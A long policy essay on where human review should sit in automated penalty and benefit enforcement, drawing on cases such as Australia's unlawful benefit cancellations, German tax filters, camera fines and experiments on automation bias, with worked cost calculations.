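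The cost of a check depends mostly on how long it takes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on American food benefits, assumes five minutes per flag and also tests 2.5 and ten minutes. At $30 an hour, a five-minute check costs $2.50, which raises the threshold for the fine to 2.6%. A ten-minute check would raise it to 4.7%.

Official figures on appeals suggest that $60 is low for benefits. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Personal Independence Payment* (2025) puts the cost of an internal reconsideration of a British disability benefit decision at £82 in 2024–25. According to a government answer to a *Parliamentary Written Question*, the average case at the social security tribunal cost £257 in 2013–14 and £1,091 in 2021–22. The average rose largely because the number of cases the tribunal closed fell from 544,000 to about 92,000 while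 its total costs fell by less than a third, so one extra appeal probably costs less than £1,091. Even raising k to $1,000 adds only 2% to the loss from a wrong benefit stop, because so few people appeal.

An authority that looks only at its own budget will reach a very different answer, because it doesn't bear H or h, and the only part of L it pays is the $6 average cost of appeals. For the fine, an early check would then be worth its cost only if almost half of all flags were wrong, and that share would have to be even higher if the authority keeps the money from wrong fines. Someone outside the authority needs to insist on counting the harm to the people it penalises.

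How to count that harm is disputable. Mashaw pointed out that money a disability claimant wrongly loses stays with taxpayers, so the real loss depends on how much more she needs it than they do. When he wrote, the average claim was worth about $30,000 and the agency spent less than $500 on deciding one, but that gap does not by itself justify spending far more on accuracy. Someone who takes the same view of fines might count only the distress and wasted time. If that came to $50 for a fine that stands, early review would pay only above about 6%.

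For benefits, the weakest figure is the $50 loss from letting a false claim continue. Mashaw counts among the harms of paying people who don't qualify the work they would otherwise have done and the resentment of taxpayers. If the loss per false claim is more than about $420, early review is no longer worthwhile when the software's error rate is 0.5%. At an error rate of 2%, it would still be worthwhile even with a loss of $4,000 per false claim. Checking benefit stops is therefore still justified unless the software is very accurate or the losses are very large.

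By this calculation, a first check is clearly justified for Queensland's cameras. Even if only a tenth of the images that reviewers rejected showed innocent drivers, almost 10% of the software's flags would have been wrong, well above every threshold in the table. The case for the officials' second check is less clear. If a tenth of their rejections were wrong flags, those flags made up about 1.7% of the cases that reached the officials, roughly the break-even rate for an illustrative fine.

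### What the sum leaves out

People may want human involvement for reasons other than accuracy. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of hiring systems. Human involvement made them about 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system, roughly the same effect as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. A right to have a person review a rejection added about 16 points.

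Job seekers didn't value appeals more when errors were common, as they should have if they wanted appeals only to correct errors. The researchers hadn't told them how well the second look worked, and choosing between imaginary employers is very different from receiving a fine. Still, the result suggests that an accurate system with no one to talk to would lack something people want, and that an appeal provides a good part of it.

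Average losses can look similar even when access to appeal is very unequal. Suppose 18% of wrongly fined people appeal in one district and 2% in another, and 70% of appeals succeed in both. The sum gives an average loss of about $191 in the first district and $199 in the second, a difference of only 4%. Yet wrongly fined people in the first district are nine times as likely to get their money back. A $200 fine may also cause a missed rent payment in one district and matter very little in the other.

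The calculation also treats mistakes as separate, although one bad rule can produce thousands of them. If a wrongly mapped bus stop leads to 1,000 fines and 70 drivers win on appeal, the total loss is $194,800. If the authority follows up the first successful appeal and promptly refunds everyone, the loss falls to about $40,000. For shared errors, a single appeal can do more good than checking every photograph.

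But the driver who brings that appeal gains only her own refund. Shavell notes that appellants may not share in the wider benefits of a reversal, so some valuable appeals may never be brought. Courts can still use the appeals they do receive to address wider problems. According to *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, American federal courts use individual cases to identify entrenched problems and push agencies to fix them. The Australian tribunal also identified the problem with Robodebt, but it had no comparable way to make the department act.

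Delay is missing as well, and counting it usually favours an early check in enforcement. Mashaw invented an example with 100,000 disability decisions a year, in which checks before the decisions took effect would prevent 1,000 more errors than later checks. Each error would last 60 months, so the early checks would avoid 60,000 more months of wrong payments. Holding back 5% of cases for three months to check them would cause at most 15,000 months of delay. His claimants were waiting for money, whereas a person facing a penalty keeps hers during the review, so the authority bears most of the delay.

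### When can an authority rely on appeals?

Leaving human review to appeal is easiest to defend when a refund undoes nearly all the harm. It is not enough for most benefit stops, licence withdrawals and immigration status decisions, unless the authority delays enforcement until any appeal is over and people reliably know they can appeal. For a fine, a fast appeal may be enough. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal completes a quarter of its cases within seven days and over 40% within 14.

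Other tribunals are much slower. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly, October to December 2025* puts the open caseload across most British tribunals at 831,000, up 19% in a year. IFS's *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* explains that compulsory internal reconsideration keeps many benefit cases out of the tribunal. This reduces the backlog, but an authority can't assume that a case that stops there was decided correctly, because the claimant may have given up.

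The person must also learn of the penalty in time and be able to recognise the mistake. A parking notice that gives the street and the hour usually allows this, but a fraud score or a debt calculated from a formula over several past years usually doesn't. Objecting should cost her little more than paying, so she should keep any early-payment discount until somebody has answered her. The appeal body must be able to look at the facts afresh, and the authority must prove its case with data that she can see.

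An authority cannot learn from any of this how many of its unappealed penalties are wrong. To find out, it needs to re-check a random sample, as suggested earlier for camera fines, and it should compare the error rate with a threshold that counts the harm to the people affected. The sample has to be large enough to show whether the true rate is above or below that threshold. Even if ten fines in a sample of 1,000 were wrong, the true rate could still be just above the illustrative threshold for a fine. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), an American legal blog, Mashaw was already calling on agencies in the 1970s to adopt this kind of quality assurance, because fair hearings alone would not make decisions accurate.

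When a sample or an appeal reveals a mistake that affects other cases, the authority must reopen those cases without waiting for each person to ask. An authority that does all this can reasonably leave human review of a $200 fine to appeal if fewer than about one in 60 of its software's flags are wrong. HMRC's original child benefit checks, which stopped payments before asking families for proof, would have met almost none of these conditions.

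## Where can human judgement be placed earlier, and for which cases?

An authority that can't rely on appeals can use human judgement earlier without having staff review every case. Staff can check the rule before they check any cases, review only some cases, or ask the affected person before deciding. These options catch different mistakes, so most authorities will need more than one.

| Where a person comes in | Example | What it catches best | Main weakness |
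| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking the rule before launch | Missing from Australian benefit cancellations after 2022 | Legal mistakes that affect everyone | Needs repeating after every change |
| Every high-stakes or discretionary case | Planned for the same cancellations from 2027 | Penalties that are lawful but inappropriate | Staff may answer the wrong question |
| A trial with warning letters | Victoria's phone cameras in 2023 | Wrong maps and settings | Few people dispute a warning |
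| Every flag | Queensland's phone cameras | Mistakes visible in the evidence | Costly if most flags are right |
| Doubtful cases only | German income tax | Mistakes the software can anticipate | Misses confident mistakes |
| Random samples | German income tax | Mistakes nobody anticipated | Protects few people directly |
| A notice before the decision | British child benefit since the 2025 errors | Facts only the person knows | Misses people who don't reply |
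| One-way automation | Camera software that deletes images | Penalties without any human check | Reviewers still miss wrong flags |

### Checking the rule first

The check that takes the least staff time happens before the software has flagged anyone. Officials compare what the software does with what the law requires, for example by running invented cases with known answers through it. In New South Wales, one such case could have been a provisional driver passing a phone to her friend. Four people working on this for a month would spend about 640 hours, while checking 100,000 fines for three minutes each would take 5,000. This check can find mistakes that would otherwise recur in thousands of cases, though it can't find a misread photograph.

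Officials have to repeat the check whenever the law or the software changes. Australia's employment department didn't do this in 2022, and people lost their benefits unlawfully for more than two years.

### A discretion that nobody used

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalises unemployed people who miss compulsory tasks such as job interviews or appointments with an employment service. Missing a task without a valid reason can lead to a demerit. After five demerits and two assessments of whether the person can manage the tasks, the next failure costs one week's payment and the second costs two weeks' payment. The third leads to cancellation, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

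Until April 2022, an official who found no reasonable excuse for the third of these failures had to cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so the official also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. It might not be if, for example, someone missed a morning appointment without a good excuse but turned up that afternoon.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the agencies had changed neither their procedures nor the computer system. An official still decided only whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If not, the official recorded the failure and the system automatically cancelled the payment. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded that the cancellations were unlawful because nobody had exercised the new discretion.

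An official had looked at each case before the payment stopped, so the framework had early review. But the official was applying the test in the old law. An authority that checks only whether a person took part would have missed the problem, as the agencies' own quality checks did.

The mistake began while the department was drafting the amendment. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the automated process worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the new wording. The department told the Ombudsman it had not expected the amendment to change its practice. One meeting with the people who ran the software might have exposed the misunderstanding.

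The department made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, before it stopped in July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that 46% of those affected were First Nations people, who made up about 16% of people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness. By December 2025, 604 people had received compensation averaging about A$1,445, roughly four weeks of the basic payment. The Ombudsman criticised the department for expecting people who wanted more compensation to find old records of their losses, although the department had made the error.

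At an hour per case, having a person exercise the discretion in the 985 decisions would have taken only about a quarter of one full-time job over those 27 months. It is unclear whether software could lawfully exercise it instead, because Australian courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating one.

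The government has since committed to involving humans in key parts of the process and to using discretion properly where the law requires it. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan, the secretary of the employment department (DEWR), expected these cancellations to resume in early 2027. According to DEWR, two other powers resumed on 26 October 2026. One lets the department cancel people's payments if it has suspended them and the people don't get back in touch within four weeks.

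That power affects far more people. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) counts more than 80,000 cancellations in one year before the pause. Checking that many would take about eight full-time staff at ten minutes each, or about 50 at an hour each. The department has promised safeguards, including better guidance for decision-makers, but the advocacy groups doubt that the agencies have enough staff even to handle the extra phone calls.

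### Using warnings as a test

Some mistakes show up only when the software is used on real streets and with real records. A trial period lets an authority find them before anyone has to pay a fine. Victoria sent its advisory letters mainly so that drivers could get used to the phone-detection cameras, but such letters can also help to test a system. If one bus stop generates 200 warnings in a week and similar stops generate five each, an official should visit the stop and check its sign.

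A lack of complaints during a trial proves little, because drivers have little reason to dispute a warning letter that carries no fine. The authority would learn more by phoning a few hundred randomly chosen people who received one. It would also need to repeat the trial after a major change, since a test of last year's software in summer light may be a poor guide to how this year's version performs in winter.

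### Which flags are worth a look?

Once a system starts issuing real fines, the most thorough option is to have a person check every flag, as Queensland does. This makes sense in Queensland because reviewers there reject about 95% of flags. In a system where most flags are right, reviewers would spend nearly all their time confirming them.

The alternative is to check only doubtful flags. The mathematical basis for this comes from C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters in the 1950s. A machine could guess at a smudged letter or leave it for a person. Chow showed that it should leave the letter to the person when the expected loss from guessing was greater than the cost of asking. For a flag, this means asking a person when

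p × L > c

where p is the chance that this particular flag is wrong, L is the loss from a wrong penalty and c is the cost of a check. With the illustrative fine from the earlier calculation, L is $194.80 and c is $1.50, so a person should see any flag with more than a 0.8% chance of being wrong.

This simple version assumes the reviewer is always right. The earlier break-even figure of 1.7% assumes a reviewer who catches only 60% of wrong flags and releases 1% of guilty drivers. That figure was an average for deciding whether to check all flags or none, but an authority can apply it to each flag separately.

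Checking every flag gained almost nothing in the earlier example, where 170 of 10,000 flags were wrong. But suppose the software can sort its flags by how doubtful they are.

| | Clear flags | Doubtful flags | All flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong flags | 40 (0.5%) | 130 (6.5%) | 170 (1.7%) |
| Wrong flags a reviewer would catch | 24 | 78 | 102 |
| Cost of checking | $12,000 | $3,000 | $15,000 |
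| Net gain from checking | −$11,300 | $11,300 | About zero |

If reviewers check only the doubtful flags, they do a fifth of the work and catch 78 of the 102 wrong flags they would catch by checking every flag, so 24 more innocent people are fined. About one in 15 of the flags they check is wrong, compared with one in 59 when they check them all, which should make the wrong ones easier to notice. For the illustrative benefit stop, where the break-even point is 0.37%, even the clear group is worth checking. High-stakes decisions therefore usually need a person to check every case, unless the software is extremely accurate.

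Doubtful flags may also be harder to judge. If the reviewer releases 5% of the guilty drivers among them, the threshold for the fine rises to 3.4%, which is still well below 6.5%.

### When there aren't enough reviewers

Chow's rule doesn't limit how many cases go to a person. If 2,000 flags are above the threshold and the staff have time for 500, the authority has to choose among them. The most doubtful ones aren't always the best choice. A reviewer may be able to tell a wallet from a phone when the software can't, but she too will be guessing if the picture is almost black.

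In an approach called "learning to defer", researchers train a model on past cases with known answers and on reviewers' decisions in those cases. The model learns to send reviewers the cases that people judge better than the software does. It might send the wallet case to a reviewer and, if the authority allows this third outcome, treat the black picture as too poor to support a fine.

Early versions could overload the best reviewer by sending her all the difficult cases. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Jean Alves and colleagues, 2024) limits how many cases each reviewer gets. In tests on bank fraud with teams of nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4% compared with simpler ways of assigning cases. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Cuong Nguyen, Thanh-Toan Do and Gustavo Carneiro, 2025) also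 controls how much work goes to each person and to the software. Its method can learn even if each reviewer has seen only some of the training cases, as is normal in an office.

Training the model still requires knowing which of those decisions were right, and an authority seldom does. If the reviewers' past decisions are treated as the truth, the model will learn that reviewers never make mistakes. Appeals don't solve this, because so few people appeal. The blind re-checks suggested earlier for camera fines would provide better evidence of which decisions were right.

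### What a confidence score can't reveal

Sorting flags by how doubtful they are works only if the software's estimates match how often it is actually wrong. An authority can test this by taking 500 flags that the software rates as 2% likely to be wrong and having people investigate them carefully. About ten should be wrong. If 30 are, the real risk is 6%, and reviewers should see many of the flags that looked safe. Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that many modern neural networks gave confidence scores that were too high, and that a simple adjustment could correct much of the error. A new camera or a change in the weather can make the adjusted estimates inaccurate again.

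The software must also be designed to refer uncertain cases to a person. The EDPS warns that without such a mechanism, a system can register high uncertainty and still proceed. In its example, a benefits system should alert an official when someone's income records conflict with what she declared. A fixed-rule program can do this without a confidence score, as long as its designers list the conflicts that should stop it.

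Confidence estimates would not have helped the drivers whom New York ticketed because of configuration errors. The software may correctly report, with 99.9% confidence, that a car is standing at a mapped bus stop even though the map is wrong. This confidence measures how well the evidence fits the programmed rule. Cases that rest on a wrong rule can therefore receive very high scores, and an authority that checks only low-confidence cases will miss them.

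A random sample gives these cases the same chance of a check as any other. If an authority investigates 1% of its fines at random, an error affecting 300 of them has a 95% chance of appearing in the sample at least once, but an error affecting 50 has only a 39% chance. Sampling is therefore good at finding widespread errors but can easily miss those that affect few fines. It also helps only if the reviewer checks the sign or the statute as well as the photograph.

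### Germany's combination of filters and samples

German tax law requires both methods. Since 2017, tax offices have been able to assess income tax entirely by machine, with a filter that picks out risky returns. The filter looks for things such as a type of income the person has never declared before, or figures that differ sharply from last year's. Under section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code, any such system must meet at least four conditions:

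- it selects enough cases at random for officials to review comprehensively;
- officials review the cases that the filter picks out;
- officials can choose further cases for comprehensive review themselves;
- the authorities regularly check whether the system is doing its job.

This design is sensible for penalties too. The filter finds known risks, the random sample can find unknown ones, and an official who notices something odd can act without waiting for either. The filter's details stay secret if publishing them would help people evade tax, which is reasonable but makes the system harder for outsiders to judge.

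In practice, the random sample has been the weak part. The law doesn't say how many cases are "enough". The state of Rhineland-Palatinate sampled 3% of its cases and later cut this to 2%, the level in other states. That is about 26,000 of its more than 1.3 million yearly assessments. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the state's auditors, examined 488 assessments from the sample and found that officials had handled 60% of them inadequately. Officials had investigated the facts in only one case in five. They treated the random cases much like the rest, following the filter's hints, even though the sample was meant to find what the filter had missed.

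Careless checks make the filter look better than it is. If 4% of a system's decisions are wrong and the people checking the sample notice only 40% of the mistakes, the authority will measure an error rate of 1.6%. In the camera example, that measured rate would be just below the break-even point, although the real rate was more than twice as high.

The state's tax administration replied that officials had handled most of these cases before their training, and that results were already improving. The auditors still wanted officials to have clear written instructions, including to ask for receipts and not to accept a claim just because it sounded plausible. Auditors in Bavaria and Berlin had found similar problems.

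Tax authorities mostly worry about losing revenue, and a sample of returns can show what the filter let through. An enforcement authority should also sample the penalties it is about to impose, because the wrongly flagged cases are among them.

### Asking the person before deciding

If a notice had invited a reply before the decision, a reviewer in New South Wales could have learned about the friend in the passenger seat, which none of these checks could have revealed. HM Revenue and Customs now gives British families a month to respond before it stops their child benefit. In Australia, the Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended that people in the framework's penalty stage should ideally have five days to get back in touch or give a valid reason before the system suspends their payment. The Ombudsman's report found that automatic suspensions made it harder for people to challenge penalties.

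A notice also helps direct staff time, because an official reads the replies and each one contains information the software didn't have. If 40% of wrongly flagged people reply and officials accept nine in ten of their explanations, that clears 36% of the wrong flags. If a reviewer then catches 60% of the rest, the total rises to about 74%. It will be lower if the wrong flags that remain after the notice are also harder for a reviewer to catch.

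The authority must not treat a failure to reply as an admission of guilt, as Michigan did. It still has to prove its case against someone who doesn't reply, and these cases should be included in the random sample because some of the letters will have gone to old addresses.

German tax law shows how easily automation can remove this step. Section 91 of the Fiscal Code normally gives people a chance to comment before a decision that affects their rights, but it lets an authority skip this when it issues decisions by automated means. The exception saves work in routine assessments that follow the person's own return. It would be wrong for penalties, because a person has more need to comment when no official will look at her case.

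### Letting software clear people but not penalise them

Software can also be allowed to decide in only one direction. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes this for humanitarian aid. The software ranks households and queues them for a person to consider, but it "may not reject anyone on its own." Nowak has trained the model only on an invented population, not on real aid decisions.

In enforcement, one-way automation means that software may close a case in the person's favour, but a human must decide on any penalty. In New South Wales, the software behind phone-detection cameras already deletes most images without anyone seeing them, but it can't send a fine. The payroll check for child benefit similarly clears parents who are plainly working in the UK and leaves the others for further inquiry. Such a system keeps most of the savings from automation, since the great majority of drivers and claimants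 have done nothing wrong.

The review queue needs a rule for cases that nobody reaches. In Athens, about 7,500 flags were still waiting when the first figures leaked. If such cases become fines after a deadline, drivers are fined without any human decision. If they lapse, some guilty drivers escape, but the authority has an incentive to hire enough reviewers or flag fewer people. The problem is harder in aid programmes, because money may run out before anyone reviews the households at the bottom of the list, and they then get nothing even though no machine has rejected them.

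One-way automation can also spread the risk of a wrong penalty unevenly. The Athens cameras had trouble detecting seatbelts against dark shirts. If the software clears people in light shirts and sends those in dark shirts to reviewers who miss some of its errors, people in dark shirts will receive more undeserved fines. Authorities should compare who gets cleared automatically as well as who gets fined.

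### Does early review use up the savings?

Queensland's figures suggest that an authority can have people check the machine's work and still benefit from automation. Suppose the company's reviewers spend 30 seconds on each of the 2.7 million flags, and two officials then each spend a minute on every one of the 137,000 that remain. The review would take about 27,000 hours, or 17 full-time staff, for a system that made 208 million assessments. At $30 an hour, it would add about $7 to the cost of each fine.

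The objection is stronger where software produces few wrong flags and each check takes longer. By the earlier estimate, checking every London penalty notice would need nearly 300 staff. Checking only the most doubtful fifth would need about 60, and investigating a random 10,000 for 20 minutes each would need two more staff. Officers on foot issue many of these notices, so the figures are only a rough guide to the scale of the work. Sixty salaries are an expense, but an authority that issues nine million penalties a year can't call them unaffordable without saying how many wrong penalties the checks would prevent.

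German tax offices still involve people in most income tax assessments. The share handled entirely by machine rose from 12.9% in 2022 to 16.7% in 2024, according to *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025), a government answer to members of parliament. Over the same period, the offices' staff fell by only about 700, to 96,900, and nearly 6,900 posts were vacant. The figures don't show how any saved time was used, but with that many vacancies, even a modest saving on simple returns could free officials for cases that need them.

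An assurance review compared Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework with systems in New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, which have automated benefit enforcement less. According to InnovationAus' *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier*, none of the four relied on high automation, and they used it mostly for analysis. This shows that a country can run a benefit system without letting software cancel payments, though it doesn't prove that the four countries make better decisions.

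## How can an early human review be made effective?

After an authority chooses which cases a person will review before a penalty is issued, it still has to make sure the reviewer would notice a mistake. Regulators recommend many ways to do this, but researchers have tested only a few of them, mostly on people who don't review penalties for a living.

### Judging the case first

One remedy for automation bias is to hide the software's answer until the reviewer has given her own. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people stop and think before they accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose.

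*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three such designs on 199 online workers. The workers identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. In the ordinary version, the advice and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing versions, people had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the advice.

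| | Right answers, all pictures | Right answers when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 42% | 49% | |
| Advice shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

On pictures the AI got wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers, but people who never saw its advice still did much better. Overall accuracy barely changed. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that forcing designs also make people less likely to follow correct advice.

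People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64), though no harder to work with. Those who most liked and trusted the design they used tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An authority that chooses its screens by staff preference may therefore pick one that makes staff more likely to miss the AI's mistakes.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether it helps to have people judge before they see the AI's answer, in a setting closer to enforcement. They asked 150 people to assess a defendant's guilt from witness statements in three criminal cases. In the last case, a supposed AI contradicted the evidence. Of those who judged before seeing its answer, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. But after the first group saw the AI's answer and could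 confirm or change their own, 43% were right, which was not significantly better than the 34% who were right in the usual order, with the AI's answer first.

So asking for an early opinion isn't enough if the reviewer then abandons it because of the software's answer. An authority could record the reviewer's first answer. If she finds no offence but changes her mind after seeing the software's answer, a colleague who has seen neither answer could decide. This seems a sensible response to the experiment, although Agudo and colleagues didn't test it.

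In enforcement, the software's result is also hard to hide from the reviewer, because if the queue contains only flagged images, she knows the result before she opens one. The authority could mix in some images that the software had cleared, which would add 25% to the work if they made up one in five of the images. It would also have to keep those images for longer, which would somewhat reduce privacy. A less demanding option is to hide which offence the software flagged and ask the reviewer what, if anything, the driver did wrong.

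Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI's advice need not take longer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) found that radiologists who had to record a provisional decision first spent no more time on the task, although they considered the AI's advice less useful. A compulsory 30-second wait, by contrast, would have added 22,500 hours, or the work of about 14 full-time staff, for the 2.7 million flags that Queensland's contractor reviewed in 2024.

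These designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. They failed especially with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

### Two independent reviewers

A second reviewer may catch what the first one missed, as Victoria's process assumes. The EDPS describes two options. The second reviewer can see the first decision and confirm or challenge it, or both can decide without knowing each other's answer. Separate decisions protect better against automation bias, because a reviewer who sees an earlier approval can be swayed by a colleague as well as by the software.

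A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same mistakes. Suppose each catches 60% of wrong flags, and a penalty goes out only if both approve it. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would catch 84% between them. But if each catches 90% of the easier half of wrong flags and 30% of the harder half, each still catches 60% overall, and together they catch only 75%. Two reviewers also cost twice as much as one and release more guilty people. The EDPS gives no figures on how many more mistakes a second reviewer catches in practice, so an authority would have to measure this itself.

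### Planting wrong flags

Enforcement authorities could copy a method from airport security called threat image projection. It inserts realistic but fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, and the screener then learns whether she caught them. The EDPS recommends the method because people become less vigilant when a system rarely fails in an obvious way, but it cites no trial of the method on penalties. The ICO's *Human review*, a page of audit advice, suggests a similar exercise called "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information.

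Suppose an authority plants 200 wrong flags among its reviewers' ordinary cases, and they cancel 120. The catch rate is 120 ÷ 200, or 60%. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.068

or about 7 points, so the true rate for flags like these probably lies between 53% and 67%. At three minutes each, the planted flags take ten hours of staff time. The result is precise enough to use in the earlier calculation for a $200 fine. Early review paid there once 1.7% of flags were wrong, and a catch rate anywhere in this range would keep that threshold between about 1.5% and 1.9%.

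The same test can show whether review protects some groups less well than others. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 wrong flags on one group and 50 of 100 on another, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The sample is too small to rank individual reviewers, though, because one who catches 12 of 20 planted flags could have a true catch rate of roughly 40% to 80%.

An override rate gives much less information than planted flags do. The authority knows the right answers for planted flags in advance, but nobody knows how many of the system's ordinary outputs were wrong. An external audit of VioGén, software that assesses the risk of domestic violence in Spain, found that police officers followed the software's recommendations in 95% of cases. Officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, only 3.2% of the time, although 18% of the prisoners it rated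 as high risk went on to reoffend. These figures justify investigating, but they don't show how many mistakes the officials missed.

The authority should also plant flags that it knows to be right, since a reviewer who cancels everything has a perfect catch rate. Once it has both results, it can put the override rate to better use. If reviewers catch a share H of wrong flags, cancel a share F of right ones and override a share O of all flags, the share of flags that are wrong is

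e = (O − F) ÷ (H − F)

If reviewers override 3% of all flags, catch 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly override 2% of the correct ones (F), then the share of flags that are wrong (e) is about 1.7%. Out of 10,000 flags, about 172 would be wrong, and 69 of those would become penalties. But if F is really 1%, the estimate rises to 136 wrong penalties. Because the estimate is so sensitive to F, it can serve as a rough check on the results of the blind re-check of issued fines suggested earlier, but can't replace it.

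Planted flags have to resemble real mistakes. An empty seat flagged for a missing seatbelt is easy to spot, so the authority also needs harder cases, such as wallets, lawful exceptions and wrongly mapped bus stops, which it can take from flags it has already cancelled. The system must stop any planted flag from becoming a real penalty. Planting should also be continuous. In the example, 200 planted flags more than double the number of wrong ones in the queue, and people are better at finding errors when errors are more common. A single week of testing could therefore make reviewers look better than they usually are, while permanent planting might keep their performance at that higher level.

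Showing staff the system's mistakes during training can help too. The EDPS cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. The experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* suggest that warnings can weaken the influence of biased advice, but the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study followed discriminatory grades despite a warning.

### Time, evidence and written reasons

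The EDPS notes that confirming that a picture shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. The ICO tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload. Neither gives a figure for caseload or time per case, and the evidence on whether extra time helps is mixed. An authority could test this itself by giving some reviewers 30 seconds per image and others 90, then comparing how they handle planted flags.

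Hourly targets are a bad way to set the pace because they discourage reviewers from taking care with the cases that need it. If a reviewer must finish 120 images an hour, spending three minutes on a doubtful one uses up the time for six.

Reviewers also need information beyond the flagged image or score. The best support comes from the Allegheny County screeners, who had other records to compare with the score. An explanation written by the software is a poor substitute. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. The EDPS describes another experiment, in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

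For a parking ticket, it would help to also give the reviewer a recent photograph of the street sign, which she can compare with the map. She can't check the map against a 94% confidence score from the software. The ICO's draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) covers reviews that people request after a decision. It says the reviewer should have all the relevant data the system used and consider any evidence the person provides. An early reviewer needs the same material, but she will have the person's account only if the authority has asked for it.

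Reviewers should give written reasons when they accept the system's recommendation as well as when they reject it, so that agreeing isn't the easier choice, as it may be for officials who use the Home Office's immigration tool. Green notes that some agencies also require a supervisor to approve overrides, a practice he says researchers still need to evaluate. The ICO's audit advice calls for a log of overrides and the reasons for them. Its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), goes further and calls for a record of how a person was involved in each decision.

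Reviewers could fill in the same short form whatever they decide, stating what in the evidence shows a breach or casts doubt on it, and which exceptions they considered. If this took 20 seconds per review, it would add about one full-time job to the work of Queensland's officials, because two of them look at each of 137,000 cases. Neither regulator cites an experiment on having reviewers give reasons for agreeing, and staff might paste the same sentence every time. The authority could test whether the form helps by introducing it in one team and comparing that team's catch rate with another's.

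### Letting reviewers say no, and acting on what they find

Reviewers may have the legal power to cancel a flag but be under pressure not to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. According to the EDPS, advisers could override the software, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The ICO says reviewers should be independent and able to influence senior decisions. The evidence for this recommendation comes from cases like Poland's, not from experiments.

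Protecting any override made in good faith and judging reviewers on cases with known answers is better than requiring a minimum number of overrides. Green points out that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. If managers respond by expecting a certain number of overrides, staff can reach it by cancelling flags at random.

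Reviewers need to record why they cancel a flag, because the reason may help prevent the same mistake for thousands of other people. Somebody needs to be responsible for reading those records and have the power to change the software. In Athens, for example, a register of emergency and state vehicles could have cleared many of the flags on vehicles on duty before anyone opened the picture.

A fixed trigger makes this harder to ignore. If reviewers normally cancel 2% of flags, ten cancellations in 100 flags at one bus stop would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The authority could then suspend penalties there, reopen those it had already issued and inspect the sign. The ICO's audit advice includes a similar fallback, in which an organisation returns to manual processing while developers fix the system. In its draft guidance, the ICO adds that the system may be at fault if reviewers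 regularly change decisions that people challenge.

### Who gains from a wrong penalty?

None of these measures will work well if the people running the review gain from approving flags. Suppose a city pays its contractor $20 for each ticket. When the contractor's employee sees a doubtful image, forwarding it may earn the company $20, and rejecting it earns nothing. If only 7% of wrongly fined drivers appeal and win, as in the earlier illustration, taking the money back after each successful appeal would still leave the contractor with an average of $18.60 per wrongful ticket. To remove the gain, the city would have to charge the contractor about $286 for each ticket overturned.

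A flat fee removes the contractor's reward for each ticket, but it also gives the contractor a reason to review images as quickly and cheaply as possible. The city could link part of the fee to how well the contractor's staff handle planted flags, some correct and some wrong. The city has to choose the flags and score the responses itself, because the contractor has an interest in the result. Victoria runs the same risk by relying on some unverified figures from its contractor. The ICO tells organisations that outsource human review to check that the contractor carries it out as directed.

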